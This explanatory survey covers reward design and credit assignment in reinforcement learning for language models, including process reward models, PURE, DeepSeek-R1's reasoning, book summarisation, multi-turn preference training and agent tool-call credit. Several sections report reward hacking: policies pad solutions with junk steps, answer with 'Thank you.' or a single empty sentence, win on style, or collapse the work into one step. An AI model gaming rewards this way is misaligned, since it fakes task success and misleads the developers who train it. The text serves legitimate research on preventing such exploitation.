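The experiments in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* show that a policy can collect a large reward by adding many low-scoring steps. A process reward model scored each step of a solution between 0 and 1. One trained policy wrote a few sensible steps that scored over 0.9, then a long series of others such as "Step nothing", which scored about 0.13. Because these low scores were still positive, each extra step raised the total, which reached 146. In the training settings the paper lists, a correct answer was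 worth 5.

Researchers tried two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. "Delta" subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. When the policy update adds up the rewards from a step onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

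| Training reward | Most probable tokens (%) | Random sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The third row shows the results for the summed scores after the first of five passes through the data. Accuracy fell sharply in later passes. With both remedies, the process reward model helped slightly. Adding the corrected rewards also beat rewarding correct answers alone on five other models, with one exception on one measure.

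The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to bound the total, by rewarding each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct. This logarithm is never positive, so adding steps cannot increase the total. The textbook still warns that a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, carries this rule over to training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its weight, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a softened version that replaces each score r_i with

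r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ e^(−r_j/T),

and then adds up the results as usual. As T approaches zero, only the lowest score remains. The next table shows one of their training examples, with T = 1. In the first three steps the model plans its solution, and in the other six it carries the plan out, making its first mistake in step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
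| Process score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Weight with the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Weight with PURE | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The sum strongly rewards the planning and penalizes the attempt to solve the problem, so the model learns to plan and then stop. PURE lowers the probability of every step, with the largest reduction for the first mistake.

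A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with summed rewards collapsed at step 25, and its average score on five tests later fell from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Trained with PURE and no reward for correct answers, the model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only correct answers earned a reward. PURE also needed only about 30% as many steps to match the accuracy of answer-only training.

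PURE delayed exploitation of the learned reward but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the policy began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step from left to right, without information about whether more steps follow, so it did not penalize these answers. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from a single test of 40 questions, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests together, the combined reward was less than a point better than either reward alone. The combined reward also had the highest average with two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points.

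### Safe answers with nothing in them

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score rewards the policy for writing less. If each step independently has a 5% chance of getting a bad score, a ten-step solution has about a 60% chance of avoiding one, while a one-step solution has a 95% chance.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems using only the scores of a process reward model. One of their reward models is designed to locate the first error, so they scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Within 100 training steps, the policy had a perfect score from this reward model and zero accuracy. It answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

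Tiwari and colleagues' other reward model estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what the policy had learned, they had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the scores they received from a larger reward model in the same family.

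The policy in these tests could solve only a few of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A stronger policy might have exploited the scores less. But neither reward was a sum, so avoiding sums is not enough to prevent exploitation.

The way a system divides text into steps is another weak point. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a policy trained with a conventional process reward model learned to give empty or nonsensical answers. Changing the pattern of labels used to train the reward model stopped this, but the policy then put its whole solution into one long step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted an average score from every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. When the whole solution is a single step, a process reward model can no longer locate errors within it.

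### DeepSeek's reasons and the replies

DeepSeek-R1 became the best-known argument for doing without process rewards. An early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from rules that checked the final answer and the format, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company gives three reasons for not using process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
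- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A policy will inevitably exploit a learned process reward, and retraining the reward model costs computation and complicates training.

DeepSeek-AI found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale training their benefits were limited compared with the extra computation they required. The company notes that its failed attempts do not prove the approach cannot work. The supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives a related reason for training without a critic, which has to predict the final reward from a partial response. That prediction is unreliable because a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts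 its earlier text.

Later work weakens the first two reasons more than the third. Fu and colleagues divided attempts into quarters, so they needed no natural steps, and a prefix's value can be estimated by sampling continuations, without anyone judging whether the prefix is correct. The results of Cheng and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues largely support DeepSeek-AI on exploitation. Most of the successful uses of per-step rewards, including Setlur and colleagues', also rewarded correct answers, as did PRIME. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, PRIME's model averaged 48.9%, while another team's model, rewarded only for correct answers, averaged 48.0%.

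The third reason is not specific to process rewards either. DeepSeek-AI avoided every kind of learned reward on reasoning tasks, including rewards for the whole response, because policies exploited those too. It used a rule that checks the answer instead, but no such rule exists for a summary that readers judge by preference. Such tasks need a learned score, either for the whole output or for its steps, and none of these experiments compares the two without a reward for correct answers. The whole-output score can at least be corrected more directly. When a policy starts to produce an overrated summary, readers can compare it with an ordinary one, and the next fit of the reward will include their choice. An overrated step may be harder to catch this way, because readers who compare finished summaries never judge it separately.

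## Outputs too long to compare as wholes

Readers can correct an overrated summary only if they have time to check it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read one book. In conversations and agent tasks, the policy also can't predict how a user, website or search engine will respond, and one judgement has to guide far more choices. Zhang lists computer-use tasks with 50 to 100 turns and 200,000 to a million tokens, yet comparing two such attempts still provides at most one bit.

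A turn is one complete response from the model, together with whatever the environment sends back. The response may be a chat reply or a tool call, which is a request to another program such as a search engine. If x₁ is the opening request, y₁ the first response and x₂ the environment's reply, the probability of the whole interaction is

π(y₁ | x₁) · T(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · π(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) · …

T describes the environment and does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the policy gradient. REINFORCE therefore works as before, applied only to the policy's own tokens. But the same response can now lead to different final scores, which adds noise.

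Credit can be divided at two levels, between turns and within a turn. Suppose an agent has to find out when the Mill Street bridge will reopen. It searches for the bridge's history, then searches for the city's closure notices, opens one and answers. Most of the credit should go to the second search, and within that turn, to the words of the query rather than the brackets around it. Most of the methods below divide credit only between turns and give every token in a turn the same weight.

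### Breaking a book into parts people can judge

Wu and colleagues made the judging affordable by never asking anyone to judge a whole book during training. Their system works as follows:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises the result.
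4. This continues until one summary is left, usually after three rounds of joining.

A single GPT-3 model does all the summarising. It is trained with the method of Stiennon and colleagues, in which labellers compare two summaries of the same short input. Each summary is its own episode, and no reward passes between episodes, so the program never has to divide one score among 200 passages. The drawback is that a bad final summary doesn't lower the reward of the passage summary that caused it.

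Reading and summarising a book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time labellers needed for 100,000 small tasks, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

In the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were well below the human-written ones. Training on only the first group of passages and their joint summary worked about as well as training on all levels, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so comparisons at higher levels may have been too noisy, though Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug in their code.

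### Whether good parts make a good whole

The labellers judged each summary against the text the model had been given. At every level above the lowest, that text was a set of other summaries, so a summary could win a comparison by faithfully repeating an earlier mistake. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

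Summaries of whole books were rated lower than the outputs of any of the separate tasks, since errors from every level end up in the final summary. If each of four levels kept an important fact 90% of the time, the fact would reach the final summary about 66% of the time.

Splitting can also fail even when every comparison is correct. Suppose resentment between two characters is a main theme of a book, but it shows in only one small detail per chapter. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so labellers rightly prefer summaries without it, and the final summary then can't mention the resentment. Mystery novels have a similar problem, because the importance of a detail may only become clear chapters later.

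Splitting a task therefore preserves what people want from the whole only if they can judge each part from what they are shown. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge summaries at every level against the whole text, with the lower-level summaries as an aid and the original available for checking. The reward for the final summary would then measure what people wanted. They started with the simpler version because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once and labelling would have been harder.

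### Comparing whole conversations

People can compare whole conversations, at least up to a certain length. Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that judging single turns can be harmful. To a rater who sees only one turn, a chatbot that asks a question back looks less helpful than one that answers straight away, even though it may give a much better answer a turn later.

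The test used a simulated teacher and student. At the start, the teacher doesn't know how the student prefers to learn. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, compared complete lessons using written criteria for good teaching. The policies were small models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

One policy learned from comparisons of single replies, and another from a Bradley–Terry reward for the whole conversation. With Gemini as the judge, the second policy's lessons won 55% of the time with the smaller model and 82% with the larger. A fairer baseline labelled each pair of replies by finishing the conversation after each one and comparing the endings. Conversation-level training still won 59% of comparisons against this baseline, as scored by a smaller judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that the baseline's labels become biased as the policy changes.

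Their critic gives one value per turn instead of one per token, so there are fewer steps between the final score and the early choices. With λ = 0.95, the score keeps 63% of its weight at the first of ten turns, but almost none at the first of a thousand tokens.

Their own method, MTPO, drops the Bradley–Terry score. It rewards a conversation according to the probability that it would be preferred to another conversation generated by the current policy. The exact form of MTPO provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after KL penalties. Such a policy exists even when preferences are circular and no single score fits them. A variant of MTPO beat a policy trained on the conversation-level reward in 71% of comparisons with the smaller model and 86% with the larger.

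In a car-selling game where the reward is the sale price, MTPO also reached 57.1 by learning only from comparisons, close to the 58.4 from training on the price itself. No people judged any of these conversations, so the results show that the methods can score well with a model judge.

### Two endings from one beginning

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, which uses scores for whole conversations to assign credit to a single turn. The policy converses with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, generates two different replies, y and y′, and completes the conversation after each. A reward model scores both complete conversations. Because they share the same beginning, the difference between their scores, R − R′, equals on average the difference in value between the two replies.

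The policy then learns to match that difference by minimising

( (1/η) · [ln (π(y)/π_old(y)) − ln (π(y′)/π_old(y′))] − (R − R′) )²,

where π_old is the policy that wrote the replies and η sets the size of the update. Suppose the conversations score 7 and 5, and η is 0.5. The target for the bracket is then 1, so the new policy should raise the odds of the first reply over the second by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The user's later replies may have caused part of the gap, but over many pairs such accidents average out. As in DPO, the unknown normalising constant cancels, and the method needs no critic.

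In the main experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the user in conversations of up to five turns. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's replies to those of the 8-billion-parameter starting model.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn of existing conversations | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
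| Same loss as REFUEL, last turn only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Same loss, beginnings from existing conversations | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

DPO made the model worse. The model had learned to reply in conversations that other models wrote, but in the test it had to continue its own. REFUEL's lead over the second and third rows is small given that each figure comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points. REFUEL beat the much larger Llama model only on the fourth and fifth turns and trailed it on average.

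### Splitting one rating among the turns

Often a long conversation has only one rating, and there is no second conversation to compare it with. The CANDOR dataset contains 1,656 video calls between two people, averaging 159 turns, and participants rated afterwards how positive they had felt. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) fits a reward to each turn by least squares so that the rewards add up to the rating, and estimates the sum from a random sample of turns to save computation. It also uses the listener's facial expressions as a hint.

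*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide a conversation's rating among one speaker's remarks, given the transcript and the rating. In a second version, the model also receives descriptions of the listener's gaze, voice and expression. A small network is trained to predict these shares, and its predictions serve as the reward for training a Llama 2 chatbot with PPO. The table compares the mean squared error of the summed rewards with how often crowd workers said they would talk to the resulting chatbot again.

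| Reward for each turn | Error of the sum | Would talk to it again (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 16.3 |
| Least squares | 172–188 | 2.3 |
| Least squares and facial expressions | 177 | 23.3 |
| Language model, transcript only | 25 | 20.0 |
| Language model, transcript and listener's reactions | 24 | 21.3 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same error, but one reward ruined the chatbot and the other produced the most popular one, so an accurate total is poor evidence that the right turns got the credit. The transcript-only rewards were also no higher for remarks that made the listener look happy. On shorter, synthetic dialogues, workers chose the chatbot trained on them less often than the untrained one (3.7% against 5.3%). Each reward and chatbot comes from a single training run, and small changes to the prompt can change the shares considerably.

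### Credit for an agent's tool calls

In November 2026, *ProCAP* called credit assignment a shared bottleneck for agents that learn mainly from final outcomes. Even a failed attempt can contain useful turns.

*TRACE* (2026) uses the known correct answer to identify these turns. After each tool call, a frozen language model calculates the probability of the correct answer, and the reward depends on how much it has changed. If a search raises the probability from 1% to 10%, its logarithm rises by 2.3. These rewards cancel over a series of calls, as in potential shaping, so an agent gains nothing by repeating searches. The method needs a reference answer, so it can't be used for tasks where people only prefer one result to another.

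Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use information that the agent produces anyway. A long search fills the model's context, so the model has to replace its history with a summary. They ask it to cite the turns that provided important evidence, and then compare the citations across several attempts at the same question. GRPO gives each attempt one weight for all its tokens. Self-Credit multiplies that weight for cited turns:

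- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets a boost. The boost is larger if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and it disappears if any failed attempt cites one.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn can get an extra penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a similar turn.

Uncited turns keep their ordinary weight. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches in a fixed collection of documents.

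| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken after the same observation | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| SUPO, with summaries but no credit for turns | 36.9 | 32.1 |
| ECHO, which credits turns the model chose to keep | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Self-Credit, random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| Self-Credit, no comparison between attempts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
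| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |

Boosting random turns gave about the same accuracy as SUPO, so uneven weights do not help by themselves. With the model's own citations but no comparison between attempts, the smaller model did worse than with SUPO. But the test has only 83 questions, so the 5.6-point lead over ECHO amounts to fewer than five of them.

Assigning credit to individual turns can also hurt performance. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, GiGPO reached 13.3%, while plain GRPO reached 34.3% and the untrained model 23.4%. Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute to the result independently, which is often false. For example, opening a document may help only because of what an earlier search found.

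Sampling continuations after every turn would avoid that assumption, but each continuation may require a fresh copy of the environment and real tool calls. Zhang describes AgentPRM, a 2025 method that instead trains a turn-level critic by temporal-difference learning, and reports that it is eight times more sample-efficient than labelling turns with continuations.

### Model judges and rubrics

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person, often using a list of criteria called a rubric. Wu and colleagues gave their human labellers a short rubric, with coverage, accuracy and coherence as the main criteria and abstraction as a fourth for the higher levels. A rubric divides the judgement by criterion instead of by passage, so each criterion can still apply to the whole text.

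The difficulty of judging depends on what the judge has to check. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model only had to decide whether the final answer meant the same as the reference answer, which takes no longer after 60 turns than after six. Gemini Ultra had to assess entire lessons for clarity, enthusiasm and the student's participation, with no reference. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that training with such a judge aims to match its preferences rather than a human rater's. If the judge overlooks the same flaws as the policy, a higher score may not mean a better lesson.

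Judges can also score single turns. One 2025 design in Zhang's survey uses automatic checks where a turn has a checkable result, such as code that runs, and a model judge for planning and communication. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Another system, TARL, used a model judge to assess every turn and raised the pass rate on a test of tool-using agents by more than 6% over strong baselines.

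Some judges see the finished attempt and the correct answer before they score the turns. This makes it easier to find the turn where things went wrong, but it can also lead judges to mistake luck for a turn's contribution. For example, an agent may have made the best choice available and failed because of something it had no way to discover.

### When the text cannot show whether a step helped

Zhang proves that without further assumptions, text and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed. The proof describes two worlds that produce identical records. A hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The text before the action is always the same, the action A equals Z, and the reward is always 1.

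Suppose an operator either restarts a server or leaves it alone. The server has a fault half the time. A warning light shows the fault, but the text log doesn't record it. The operator restarts the server exactly when the light is on, and the task always succeeds.

| Fault | Action in the log | Result in the log | Result of the other action, world 1 | Result of the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
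| Yes | Restart | Success | Failure | Success |
| No | Leave alone | Success | Success | Failure |

In world 1, restarting always works and leaving the server alone works half the time, so a restart raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In world 2, a restart lowers the chance by the same amount. The logs are identical in both worlds, so no critic, judge or reward model trained only on them can distinguish the two, even with more logs of the same kind.

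The example depends on the operator seeing something that the log leaves out. A policy that is given only the text and chooses at random would sometimes restart a healthy server and sometimes ignore a faulty one. Over many attempts, restarts would succeed 100% of the time in world 1 and 50% in world 2, so reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts can still find the average effect. The problem is serious for learning from the logs of people or systems that had more information than the text, and for judges who must explain a single finished attempt.

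A program that has saved the faulty server's state can remove the ambiguity by returning to the moment before the restart and leaving the server alone. The task then fails in world 1 and succeeds in world 2. Zhang proves that the average difference between such paired runs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that both runs start from the same complete state and continue under the same policy, scoring and sources of randomness. The effect is relative to a stated alternative, since a restart may be better than doing nothing but worse than repairing the fault.

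In its experiments, REFUEL needs to restore only the text of the conversation, because the simulated user responds only to that text. A real user remembers the first reply, so REFUEL can't test a second reply on the same person in the same state.
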